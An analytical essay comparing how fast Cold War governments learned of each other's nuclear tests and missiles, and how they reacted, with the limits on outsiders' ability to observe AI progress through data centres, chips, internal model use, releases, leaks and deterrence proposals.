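In the three weeks after the TASS announcement in 1957, analysts received a good set of U-2 photographs, learned of Khrushchev's remark to Daladier, and could review the intercepts again. They had no laboratory results to wait for, but seven intelligence organisations then had to agree on the wording. According to the CIA text, the FBI abstained because the subject was outside its jurisdiction.

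The similar totals are therefore mostly a coincidence. Official review sometimes took less than a month. In 1961, the agencies issued their special estimate on the Soviet resumption of testing six days after the year's first explosion, but they were assessing by then familiar weapons and a test that Moscow had announced beforehand. The slow judgements all concerned something new, such as the first Soviet hydrogen bomb, which the Bethe panel took 30 days to assess. Officials had no earlier Soviet case for comparison, so they had good reason to ask for a second opinion.

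Within 22 days of the 1949 test, American officials had established only that a bomb had exploded and what it was made of. They took years to learn the correct date and place. They wrongly dated the test to 27 August, and Sands and colleagues found American papers that placed it in various locations, including the north-east shore of the Caspian and the area around the Aral Sea, which is almost 1,500 kilometres from the real site.

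### What made a lag long or short

For fallout, the time to the first signal is roughly the debris's travel time plus the wait for an aircraft:

lag ≈ D/v + T/2

The time needed to detect debris from a test depended on the distance to the flight route, the wind speed and the interval between flights. At 1,200 kilometres a day, debris covers 6,000 kilometres in five days. Flights every two days would add a day on average if a narrow cloud arrived at a random moment, though a broad cloud would be harder to miss. Flying more often could therefore save hours or perhaps a day, but it could not shorten the time the debris took to reach the route.

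A pressure wave covers the same 6,000 kilometres in about five and a half hours, so once stations could reliably detect such waves, the first signal of a large test arrived the same day. Strauss (1955) wrote to Eisenhower on 23 November that Allen Dulles had sent him word "yesterday" of a Soviet test of 1 to 5 megatons. The actual yield was 1.6 megatons. Yield is proportional to the cube of the pressure wave's period, so if the estimate came from the period, its fivefold range corresponds to an error of about 30 per cent either way in the period. Strauss planned to wait one or two days for confirmatory data before telling the public, but he announced the test the same day he wrote.

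In 1957 the Americans could intercept messages about launch preparations at Tyuratam, but they had no system that could detect or track a missile launched from there. They learned of the August flight within five days because the Soviet government, wishing to impress other governments, announced it through TASS. If Moscow had kept quiet, strong public evidence of a rocket that powerful would have come with Sputnik, 44 days after the flight. Without Sputnik, the Americans might have had to wait 162 days, until 30 January 1958, when they first recorded signals from an ICBM re-entry.

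The American government also chose what to disclose, so the public dates are a poor measure of what it knew. In 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission said it would announce further tests in that series only if they were of greater interest. Sands and colleagues listed 176 Soviet explosions in the atmosphere through 1962, while the later compendium by Norris and Cochran, which uses the official Russian list, has 214. At least 38 tests were missing from the American public list more than two decades later, although the secret American count may have been more complete. These were presumably mostly smaller tests, and a table of famous events makes detection look faster than it usually was.

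### What the Soviet Union knew, and when

Soviet leaders often learned of American advances without having to detect anything. Most of the dates below are the latest by which someone in the Soviet government could have known of an advance, because the documents seldom record when the leaders heard.

| American event | Soviet knowledge | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First atomic bomb, 16 July 1945 | during development | before the test | spies |
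| Tests at Bikini, July 1946 | at the test | 0 days | invited observer |
| Routine fallout monitoring, from August 1948 | 23 September 1949 | about 13 months | Truman's statement |
| Two-stage hydrogen device (Mike), 1 November 1952 | 16 November 1952 | 15 days | American statement |
| Pacific test series, from May 1956 | 12 January 1956 | over three months before | American statement |
| First underground test after the moratorium, 15 September 1961 | 5 September 1961 | 10 days before | Kennedy's order |

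Invention & Technology describes how Lavrenti Beria, the police chief who ran the Soviet bomb programme, telephoned the invited observer three years later, at the 1949 Soviet test site. Beria asked whether the explosion looked like the American one, and the observer, who had been at the American tests, confirmed that it did. No American had seen a Soviet test in a comparable way.

The United States announced the Mike test well before Soviet scientists collected debris from it. The State Department (1952) records that Truman approved a statement on 12 November 1952 for release on 16 November. Soviet scientists did not capture debris until March 1953, at least 120 days after the explosion.

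Political convenience also influenced when the United States announced its tests. In his letter of November 1955, Strauss proposed announcing the next Pacific series about a week after the news of the Soviet explosion, when people who wanted to stop all tests would be less likely to object. The announcement came in January, which gave Soviet officials months to prepare aircraft and filters. The Americans never had that much warning before a Soviet series.

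But this advantage was smaller than the lags suggest, because American announcements did not explain the weapons' designs. The Soviet government learned from them that a test had happened or was about to happen, and sometimes roughly where. The first Soviet record of the two-stage idea dates from 14 months after the Mike test.

The Soviet government could also miss an advance that Washington kept secret and Soviet spies did not report. According to Burr, Moscow did not know about the American detection system until Truman's statement, about 13 months after routine monitoring began. The United States took much less time to learn of the Soviet bomb.

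### The years before the test

These figures all count from the day of an event, so they leave out how badly each side had misjudged the other's programme beforehand. When the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, American agencies still thought the most likely date was mid-1953, about 1,400 days later. The US government announced the test after 25 days. Faster aircraft or chemistry could have shortened that delay but could not have corrected the earlier forecast.

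Not all earlier forecasts had been this late. Norris and Cochran quote a memorandum of 30 September 1944 in which Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two leaders of American war research, estimated that a nation with good scientific resources could reach the American position of that day in three to four years. The United States then needed another nine and a half months to test its first bomb. Adding that time to their estimate puts a foreign bomb between July 1948 and July 1949, and the Soviet test came six weeks after the end of that period. The match was partly luck, since Bush and Conant were not describing the Soviet programme in particular. In May 1945, however, General Groves estimated that the Russians would need 20 years, partly because he believed they had no uranium.

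American agencies predicted roughly when the Soviet ICBM would be ready, but they took longer to accept its first flight than the first Soviet atomic bomb because they still needed evidence from the launch. David reports that a 1955 American estimate expected a first operational model to be ready for production in 1960 or 1961, and that another in early 1957 gave the same years for a prototype ready for use. The R-7 entered service in January 1960. The agencies had expected a payload of 1,500 pounds (about 680 kilograms), but Soviet designers had built the R-7 for a warhead of more than five tonnes.

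## What governments did once they knew

By 21 September 1949, Truman had confirmation that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. Moscow had announced nothing and the American sampling flights were secret, so he could have kept quiet.

### The argument over an announcement

The armed forces wanted an immediate announcement. The Atomic Energy Commission wanted to tell the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw it in Congress, but Truman refused because he considered it a military matter, according to the notes filed with the White House draft of his statement. *The leak that brought the H-bomb debate out of the cold* (Wellerstein, 2021) says that Truman first leaned towards secrecy, for fear of panic at home and among allies. David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman, argued passionately against secrecy. He and other advisers expected Moscow to announce the test soon, and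 thought the United States would look better if it announced it first and seemed calm.

The State Department began preparing for an announcement before the Bush panel had reported. *Memorandum by the Executive Secretary of the Policy Planning Staff (Savage)* records that George Kennan, who ran the department's planning staff, called in four officials on the afternoon of 19 September to draft answers to the questions an announcement would raise. Two days later they heard that Truman was not ready to make one. Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State, and Ernest Bevin, the British Foreign Secretary, were advising him to wait. Truman's press secretary, Charles Ross, also wanted to wait, because he thought that a presidential statement would dramatise the event and that, with strikes threatening, Americans had had about all the bad news they could stand.

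On the evening of 22 September, the British may have tried one last time to prevent the announcement. The columnist Drew Pearson claims in *Truman Unmoved By Britons On A-Bomb Story* that their embassy asked for a special aircraft to New York for this purpose. His story is hearsay, though it fits Savage's account of Bevin's advice. On Friday morning the Cabinet agreed to release the news at eleven.

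Lilienthal and those who agreed with him were wrong about Moscow's intentions, as it wanted to keep the test secret. But they were probably right to favour an announcement, because several laboratories and three governments knew about the explosion and a leak would have looked worse.

*Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test* (1949) reports the explosion in one sentence. Truman used most of the rest to argue that it was to be expected. He said his government had always taken the probability into account, quoted his own warning from nearly four years earlier that foreign research could catch up, and repeated the American call for international control of atomic energy. Wellerstein calls the claim that experts had predicted this "not entirely true, but not entirely false". This assessment is generous, because the experts had thought mid-1953 the most probable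 date.

Truman had avoided the word "bomb", but Acheson was less careful. He said he was assuming that the Soviet Union had a weapon which exploded, according to a press report from the same day, the Greymouth Evening Star's *American Policy* (1949).

### The Soviet reply

TASS answered two days later without admitting to a test. The New Zealand Press Association's *Grave Doubts Held* gives the text. TASS said that the Soviet Union was doing a lot of blasting for power stations, mines, canals and roads, which might have attracted attention abroad. It then recalled that the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, had said in November 1947 that the atomic bomb was no longer a secret. According to the Russian version, Molotov had meant that the Soviet Union had discovered the secret and "has this weapon in its possession". The English version used "had" instead of "has", which more clearly implied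 that the country had the bomb in 1947.

TASS also said there was no ground for alarm and that Moscow still favoured banning atomic weapons, according to Papers Past's *Russia and the Atomic Bomb*. The claim about 1947 may have been meant to make the explosion look like old news, giving Washington less reason for an emergency effort. It could equally have been meant to suggest that the Soviet Union had been building up a stockpile for two years.

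Few people believed the claim. A CIA survey of foreign broadcasts found that the few commentators who mentioned it dismissed it. Officials in Washington told reporters that the Soviet Union could hardly have a bomb it had never tested, and that American instruments would have detected an earlier test. They were right about the date, but they exaggerated what American monitoring could detect. The Air Force did not begin routine monitoring until August 1948, so it could easily have missed a test in 1947.

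### More bombs

In October 1949 Truman approved a large increase in bomb production, but the plan predated Joe-1. In July he had written about proposals that the armed forces were about to make (*President Truman to the Executive Secretary of the National Security Council (Souers)*). The new plants would cost about $300 million and add about $60 million a year in running costs, and the armed forces wanted to meet their new targets by January 1956. He asked Acheson, Lilienthal and the Secretary of Defense whether the expansion was necessary and how such a visible acceleration would affect relations with other countries.

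The three men reported in favour on 10 October, and Truman approved the plan nine days later. The Soviet test probably made approval quicker and easier, but it is unlikely to have been decisive, because the military had asked for more bombs while it still expected to keep its monopoly for years. The arsenal was already growing. Air & Space Forces Magazine puts it at 56 bombs in January 1949, and Wellerstein notes that the designs tested at Sandstone allowed the laboratories to make more bombs and more powerful ones.

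### The hydrogen bomb

Joe-1 had a much clearer effect on the hydrogen bomb, or "Super". American physicists had considered the idea since 1942, but *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) finds that it became a major issue for scientists only after the Soviet test, when some advisers proposed a crash programme. On 5 October Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, sent his fellow commissioners a memo. In his November *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949), he said he believed this memo had started the review of the Super. Although Strauss liked to take credit, the dates support his claim.

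The Commission consulted its outside scientists, the General Advisory Committee (1949), who met under Oppenheimer on 29 and 30 October and opposed a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. According to Wellerstein, they argued that it would take resources from atomic bombs at a bad time, that nobody knew whether a hydrogen bomb would work, and that such weapons would threaten the United States more than the Soviet Union because so many Americans lived in large coastal cities. They also said the bomb could be a weapon of genocide.

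People reacted to the Soviet test in different ways. Galison and Bernstein report that Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, had supported work on the Super since early 1947 but turned against it shortly after Joe-1. Fermi called the Super an evil thing and tried to prevent it, but reluctantly concluded that the United States would have to build one if the Soviet Union did.

Supporters of the hydrogen bomb thought the Soviet Union would inevitably build one too. According to an article by Herbert York in the archive of the human rights group ICAAD, they argued that giving up the weapon would at best mean deciding to become a second-class power. The debris from Joe-1 could not show whether they were right about the Soviet Union, because it contained no information about Soviet work on fusion. Strauss admitted as much in an August 1953 statement, also in the ICAAD archive,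 when he said the government had gone ahead because it had never assumed the weapon was beyond Soviet ability. Soviet physicists had been working on one since 1948, so the assumption was correct.

The public knew nothing of this debate until 1 November 1949, when Senator Edwin Johnson, a member of the Joint Committee, revealed it on a television programme about whether there was too much atomic secrecy. A journalist asked him why the United States should keep its reactor work secret now that the Soviets had the bomb. Johnson replied that scientists were trying to make a superbomb a thousand times as powerful as the one dropped on Nagasaki, and that this was the big secret they were so anxious to divulge. He also said that the Soviet bomb used plutonium, which hinted at how the Americans had detected it.

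Almost nobody noticed Senator Johnson's remark until the *Washington Post* reported it on 18 November. Truman was furious. When he rejected Lilienthal's case against the hydrogen bomb, he said, according to Lilienthal's diary, that there had been so much talk since the remark that he "really hasn't any alternative". Wellerstein concludes that the leak probably forced Truman's decision. It probably affected the timing, but the National Security Council had also recommended making the bomb, and it was easier for Truman to blame Johnson than to tell Lilienthal that he disagreed with him.

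On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that he had told the Commission "to continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb, according to the Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950). The phrase made the decision sound routine. His letter to Lilienthal also told the Commission and the Defense Department to set the scale and pace of the work together, and to develop the means of delivering the bomb at the same time, according to *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of Defense (Foster)*.

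### NSC 68, and the other shocks of that winter

Truman also ordered a review of American strategy on 31 January, which produced the National Security Council's *NSC 68* in April. Its terms of reference quote his order to re-examine American objectives, given the Soviet Union's "probable fission bomb capability" and the possibility that it could make a hydrogen bomb. "Probable" was still a reasonable word four months after Truman had announced the Soviet explosion, because one test did not show that the Soviet Union had bombs ready to use.

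Burr calls the discovery of Joe-1 one of the stimuli for NSC 68, which addressed the whole Soviet challenge and called for massive military spending. Other stimuli included Mao Zedong's proclamation of the People's Republic of China on 1 October 1949, eight days after Truman announced the Soviet test, and Fuchs's confession to spying in late January 1950.

Fuchs's arrest became public on 3 February, three days after the hydrogen bomb decision. A few officials may have heard of his confession sooner, but by then the argument had been going on for almost four months and its outcome was fairly clear. His case had more influence on the decision to speed up the work. He had known about early American research on the Super, and later in February the Joint Chiefs asked for an all-out effort. In March Truman declared the project a matter of the highest urgency and ordered plans for production.

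The Korean War did the most to raise the defence budget. When Truman received NSC 68, he asked what it would cost and did not yet approve it. Congress was considering a defence budget of about $13 billion for the year beginning in July 1950. North Korea attacked the South on 25 June, and by the end of that financial year Congress had voted about $48 billion. NSC 68 gave officials an argument and a plan for this increase, but it's hard to believe that Congress would have more than tripled the budget without a war.

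The intelligence agencies took longer to consider what the Soviet bomb meant. The CIA's *Estimate of the Effects of the Soviet Possession of the Atomic Bomb* had been under consideration since October 1949, but Lobner (2016) dates it to 6 April 1950, more than two months after the decision on the hydrogen bomb. Before that decision, Truman's advisers had based their arguments on the test itself and their existing beliefs about Stalin.

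### If the filters had missed it

Without the aircraft filters, American officials would probably still have learned of Joe-1 within weeks. The Navy's rain station in Alaska collected strong samples of the same debris, and Britain's routine sampling flights might also have found some. The filters therefore let the Americans know some days or weeks sooner, and provided several hundred samples that made the finding much harder to dispute.

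The rain stations and the British might also have missed Joe-1 if the debris had taken a different course or the bomb had been underground. The microphones would not have helped, because analysts found the faint signals only when they went back to the recordings. The next opportunity would have been the second Soviet test, on 24 September 1951, which produced a strong sound wave. Washington would then have learned of the Soviet bomb about two years late, and perhaps later still, since the Research and Development Board was cutting AFOAT-1's funding in September 1949 and stopped only because of Joe-1.

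Human sources could have shortened the wait. The Americans would have learned from an earlier confession by Fuchs that Moscow had had a detailed bomb design since 1945. But in July 1950 the CIA's forecasters still did not believe that spying had helped the Soviet programme, so an earlier confession might not have changed their predicted dates much.

| Decision | State of the matter before Joe-1 | Probable effect of two years' ignorance |
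|---|---|---|
| More bomb production, October 1949 | Truman had ordered a study in July | a short delay at most |
| Hydrogen bomb, 31 January 1950 | research at low priority | a delay of months, until Fuchs or the Korean War revived the question |
| NSC 68, April 1950 | no such review | no review that spring, or a different one |
| Tripled defence budget, from mid-1950 | no plan for it | little, provided the Korean War still came |

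The entry for the hydrogen bomb is the most speculative. Strauss and Teller would have kept asking for the bomb, but they would have had trouble getting the President's attention while the American monopoly seemed safe until 1953. The delay might not have mattered much technically, because American scientists found a workable design only in early 1951.

### What secrecy was worth to Stalin

Soviet leaders had wanted to hide the test because they feared that the Americans would speed up their weapons work, and they were largely right. Within eight months of the explosion, the United States had increased its bomb production, committed itself to a hydrogen bomb and drafted a plan for general rearmament. But the Americans were already planning the increase in production, and the secret could have lasted only until the Soviet Union tested again, which it had to do to improve its bombs.

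Burr writes that the bomb emboldened Stalin to support Kim Il-sung's plan to invade South Korea. He quotes Evgueni Bajanov, who wrote that Stalin "was now more confident of the Communist bloc's strength" when he approved the plan. The timing is consistent with this, since Stalin had discouraged Kim before but told him at the end of January 1950 that he was ready to help.

Bajanov's sentence fits other explanations just as well. American troops had left Korea in the summer of 1949, and Mao's victory had given the Communist side a huge army next door. "The Communist bloc's strength" describes China at least as well as it describes the Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union had very few nuclear weapons in 1950 and no good way of delivering them to the United States. The bomb may have added to Stalin's confidence, but the sentence does not show that it was decisive.

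If having the bomb emboldened Stalin, Truman's announcement of the Soviet test may have contributed, because Stalin learned from it that the Americans knew about the bomb and might therefore be more cautious.

### A claim and a satellite

Eisenhower's staff spent a morning on the August 1957 TASS announcement of an ICBM, but there is little sign that it changed any American programme. Three weeks later the intelligence agencies secretly judged that the Soviet Union had probably flown two such missiles, and that judgement had no obvious effect either. The same type of rocket launched Sputnik less than six weeks after the TASS announcement, and the American response to the satellite lasted for years.

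Eisenhower tried to play Sputnik down. *Sputnik Hype Launched One-Sided Space Race* (Scientific American, 2007) cites the NASA historian Erik Conway, who thinks the Americans were actually ahead. The Soviet Union needed larger rockets partly because its warheads were heavier, while better electronics let the Americans build smaller ones. The public saw only that the Soviet rockets were bigger. On 6 December 1957, the rocket carrying the first American satellite rose a few feet and exploded on live television. The Army's Explorer 1, which Eisenhower had approved as a backup, reached orbit at the end of January 1958.

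Eisenhower appointed James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as his science adviser and brought a committee of leading scientists into the White House. The Defense Department decided to produce both of its competing intermediate-range missiles, the Thor and the Jupiter. In February 1958 it set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency for work that no single service would do. In September Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which paid for student loans and better teaching of science, mathematics and languages. NASA opened in October.

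The ICBM had been a top priority for the United States since 1955, two years before Sputnik. The satellite's launch mainly led to more money, greater urgency and new institutions. Eisenhower learned little from it about Soviet rockets beyond what his agencies had already thought probable, but it gave voters and members of Congress a great deal of new information that they did not have to take on trust.

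The outcry in the American press also persuaded Soviet leaders to press on with Sputnik 2, Scientific American reports. Khrushchev's son recalled that they had regarded the first satellite as a "scientific amusement".

### Did visible tests speed up the race?

These cases support the view that observable tests sped up the arms race. A government that sees its rival succeed finds it politically hard to do nothing. Joe-1 led to the American decision on the hydrogen bomb within five months, and Sputnik led to a burst of spending that Eisenhower thought excessive. In 1961, the Soviet return to testing made it much harder for Kennedy to refrain from testing.

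However, when the Americans made their decision on the hydrogen bomb, they had evidence only of a Soviet atomic bomb and were guessing that a hydrogen bomb would follow. The Air Force also went beyond the evidence. By October 1949 it estimated that Soviet bombers could already drop atomic bombs on the north-western United States and return home, and could reach targets farther east on one-way flights. Burr comments that this had little to do with the actual situation, because the Soviet Union had almost no atomic bombs. Debris from one test could not correct the Air Force's estimate, since it did not show how many bombs the Soviet Union had. Fears of a "missile gap" grew from the same lack of evidence about deployed weapons.

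Good evidence did limit guessing. During the 1958–1961 moratorium, American panels argued at length about whether the Soviet Union was secretly testing underground, and could not settle the question. But nobody seriously suggested that it was exploding large bombs in the air, because the detection system would have found them. Without that system, the Joint Chiefs could have asked for preparations against any Soviet advance they could imagine.

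Detection also let American scientists compare the two arsenals. Burr and Montford report that in March 1958 a working group under Bethe advised Eisenhower that the United States should be ahead in nearly all weight classes of nuclear weapon by the end of the year, and that a monitored ban would therefore leave it with important advantages. Bethe had analysed Soviet debris himself. Without detection, the American government would have had only Khrushchev's boasts to go on and would have been much less willing to stop testing.

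### The treaty of 1963

The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed in Moscow on 5 August 1963, banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in space but allowed them underground. This division closely matches what each country could monitor from outside. Other countries could detect a test in the air from its debris and pressure waves, but they could mistake a small underground test for an earthquake. The treaty therefore needed no inspectors and has no provision for them.

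The second cause of the division was worldwide fear of fallout. The three countries had carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958. In 1954 debris from an American hydrogen bomb fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of its crew died. A tentative American study in 2001 suggested that fallout from the tests of the 1950s might have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States. The debris that made these tests easy to detect was also the main reason the public wanted them stopped, so it is hard to say how much of the treaty's scope was due to monitoring alone.

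Neither concern about fallout nor ease of detection fully explains why the Partial Test Ban Treaty covered space. An explosion far from Earth would cause little fallout, and instruments on the ground might miss it. The United States launched its first pair of satellites for detecting such explosions in October 1963, a week after the treaty came into force.

The negotiators had first sought a complete ban but could not agree on inspections. American officials had treated eight to ten inspections a year as enough to deter cheating, and Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. Khrushchev would not accept more than three and complained that the Western scientists who wanted inspections were trying to send in spies.

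The partial ban was an old idea. John McCone, Strauss's successor at the Atomic Energy Commission, suggested one in January 1959, but Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told him that it would let the Soviets break off the talks and blame the Americans. Eisenhower nevertheless offered that April to ban atmospheric tests below 50 kilometres, and the Soviet Union refused. Later American offers also failed, and until the late spring of 1963 Khrushchev rejected any agreement that did not ban underground tests.

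Long-range detection made the 1963 test ban treaty possible without inspectors, but Kennedy and Khrushchev also had to want it. The Americans could detect atmospheric tests about as well in 1959 as in 1963, so better instruments cannot explain why Khrushchev accepted a ban on them that he had earlier rejected. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments, and Khrushchev praised a conciliatory speech that Kennedy gave in June 1963. Averell Harriman, who negotiated for the United States, believed that Khrushchev wanted to use the treaty to isolate China.

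It also made the treaty easier to get through the Senate. The Joint Chiefs had argued in April that the United States needed to test in every environment to stay ahead, but they accepted the treaty on conditions, including a better national system for monitoring it. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September 1963.

The treaty ended atmospheric testing by its three original parties but not their development of weapons. Burr and Montford write that it made underground tests routine and so helped the arms race continue. The treaty does forbid any underground explosion that spreads radioactive debris beyond the borders of the country conducting it.

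France and China never signed. China exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and carried out another 22 tests in the atmosphere by 1980.

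## What an outside observer can see of AI progress

The 1963 treaty banned the tests that other countries could record from outside. Advances in artificial intelligence (AI) require no such tests. A company trains an AI model by running thousands of chips for weeks or months, and the result is a file of numbers called weights. The company can use the file, sell access to it or keep it secret. Training releases nothing that drifts across a border, but outsiders can still see much of what goes into it, and whatever the company later releases.

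### Buildings, power and chips

Large data centres are hard to hide. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, puts the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first as of November 2026. Its computing hardware can draw about 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego uses on average. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, is second at about 946 megawatts.

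Epoch finds sites through news reports and company announcements, then studies permits and satellite photographs. If it knows the number and type of chips, it multiplies the number by the server power per chip. Otherwise it estimates the power from visible cooling equipment, which is less reliable. It expects about 80 per cent of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For New Carlisle this gives a range of roughly 740 to 1,450 megawatts, so the ranking of the top two sites could easily be wrong.

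Power is also an imperfect measure of computing capacity. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), a Chinese site in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of power and computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit. That is 18 per cent of the power of Colossus 2 but, by Epoch's estimate, only 7 per cent of its computing capacity. Comparing the two sites by power alone would overstate the Chinese site's relative capacity by a factor of about two and a half.

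Data centres give early warning that more computing capacity is coming, whereas fallout could reveal a bomb only after it had exploded. Epoch projects that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, already under construction, will reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. American analysts had similar advance notice of the Soviet missile range at Tyuratam from its builders' radio messages.

The database in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered only an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing, across 86 sites, in September 2026. Other estimates start from chips instead of buildings. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) describes a count of chip sales based on financial reports and analysts' estimates, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes another that uses customs records.

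Even an exact count of chips would not show who was using them. Colossus 1 belongs to SpaceXAI, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user. Chinese organisations can rent chips in other countries, a practice the US Commerce Department moved to restrict on 16 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China uses computing power unless suppliers must check who their customers are.

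### Better models from less computing

Computing capacity is a poor guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, outperformed the earlier GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, such as coding and search. Yet it very likely used less computing in its final training run, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

Companies train models in two stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. In post-training, it practises particular tasks and learns from feedback. Most companies once used about a hundred times as much computing for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found much better ways of using post-training. In Epoch's illustration, performance that would have required $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could now be reached with $20 million of pre-training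 and the same $2 million of post-training.

Nobody could have photographed this improvement from a satellite. Its size is easier to grasp as time. Epoch finds that the computing capacity of the largest single site doubles about every seven months, so the time it takes to grow tenfold is

t = 7 × log₂ 10 ≈ 23 months

An analyst who judged progress by hardware alone and missed a tenfold efficiency gain in pre-training could be almost two years behind. Epoch warns that its tenfold figure is rough and depends on the task.

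Hardware is better evidence of a company's total effort. OpenAI probably used more computing, including experiments, to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI estimates that its spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* cites press reports that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments. An outsider cannot distinguish experiments from training or from answering customers' questions. The calcium shipments from Bitterfeld were similar evidence of the size of the Soviet programme.

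### Models at work before release

A company can use a model as soon as training ends, months before outsiders know it exists. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture about how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, a problem the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which added ten more results that summer, explained that the company had found the disproof while evaluating an unreleased model.

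OpenAI said the ten results came from "an internal version of Astra, our next major model" (quoted in Willison (2026), *1st August 2026*). Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported on 8 September that OpenAI had just released GPT-6 Astra. The model was therefore doing original mathematics at least a month before customers could use it. The gap was actually longer, because somebody had to check the proofs and write them up, but outsiders can't tell how much longer.

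OpenAI itself may not have known when its model gained a particular ability. The designers of Joe-1 knew within seconds that their bomb worked, but a company learns what a model can do by giving it tasks, and it may not try the right ones for months. Even a well-placed spy could therefore report only what the staff had noticed.

Mathematics is unusually good evidence of ability because any competent reader can check a proof, much as anyone with a receiver could listen to Sputnik. OpenAI also published versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. But a correct proof does not show how often the model failed. OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each problem, and Willison noted that it did not disclose how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve at that price. Counting failures, each solution cost about $20,000 if one attempt in ten worked, or $200,000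 if one in a hundred did.

Outsiders learn more when they choose the problems. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems of First Proof, a challenge set by leading mathematicians, and published its attempts, so readers could count the failures as well as the successes (OpenAI, *Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). The test still depended on OpenAI taking part and on experts reviewing the proofs.

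The internal use of AI that matters most to a rival is probably AI research, because a company whose models speed up its research could pull ahead without releasing anything. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public tests cannot show this speed-up and that the evidence has to come from inside the companies. Anthropic says its model, Claude, writes 80 per cent of its code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

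The company measured that share itself, and it would be hard to interpret even if an auditor confirmed it. Anthropic reports that human review of the code has become the bottleneck, and it compares the problem to Amdahl's law. If coding takes up a share p of the work and becomes k times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

If coding is 40 per cent of the work and becomes five times as fast, the work as a whole speeds up by a factor of about 1.5. If coding is 70 per cent of the work, the factor is about 2.3. An outsider who knows only that Claude writes most of the code can't tell these cases apart. The Next Web also reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, accounts for 4.5 per cent of public contributions on the code-sharing site GitHub. Outsiders can observe that activity, but they can infer little from it about research inside Anthropic.

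### Releases, leaks and theft

A rival learns most from a model's release, because it can then test the model as often as it likes. It can learn more this way, at least about that version, than the United States could learn about a Soviet bomb from radioactive debris collected on filter paper.

Released models are hard to compare. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that tests intended to stay difficult for years become too easy within months, and then no longer separate the best models. METR, which measures how long a task AI can complete, could give only a minimum for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, of "at least" 16 hours.

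Another method is to let people vote between two anonymous answers. The votes produce chess-style ratings, and the expected share of votes for a model that is d points ahead is

share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In March 2026 Anthropic's best model was rated 1,503, OpenAI's 1,481 and that of the Chinese company DeepSeek 1,424. At these ratings, Anthropic's model should win about 53 per cent of votes against OpenAI's and 61 per cent against DeepSeek's. The leads are small, but the ratings cover only models that the public can use and only the questions voters happen to ask.

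Leaks can fill in some of the rest. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, discussed Huawei's systems and his own company's computing infrastructure in unusual detail. The analysts still had to compare the technical claims with published papers and supply-chain data. Staff who change employers bring similar knowledge, but it goes out of date, as did the knowledge of the German scientists who returned from the Soviet Union.

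Stealing an AI model could be far more valuable than stealing a bomb design was. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a description of a bomb, but Soviet engineers still had to make the plutonium and build the weapon. Someone who copies a model's weights has the working model and needs only enough chips to run it.

Rival AI developers catch up quickly. Epoch expects the capabilities of the best models to become widely available in less than a year, while the first Soviet bomb came four years after the American one. Outsiders can see that the gap has closed, but they can seldom tell whether this happened through publication, departing staff, theft or independent work.

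### A deterrent that depends on watching

One prominent proposal for keeping the peace between AI powers assumes that they can observe each other's projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance through AI. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Governments would rely on espionage, openness about data centres, inspections and chip tracking to know when to act and when not to.

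The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that the proposal understates how hard reliable observation is. MIRI, a research institute that favours strict limits on AI, similarly argues in *Refining MAIM* that the lines a state must not cross are unclear and that nobody can monitor them. MIRI also doubts that sabotage would stop a project for long.

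*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that deterrence would require companies to have security strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but weak enough for foreign governments to see in. A company that protected its weights properly would also prevent a rival government from seeing its progress, and deterrence depends on that rival's confidence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that deterrence works only if the important decision-makers on each side already believe in it, and that there is always someone who does not.

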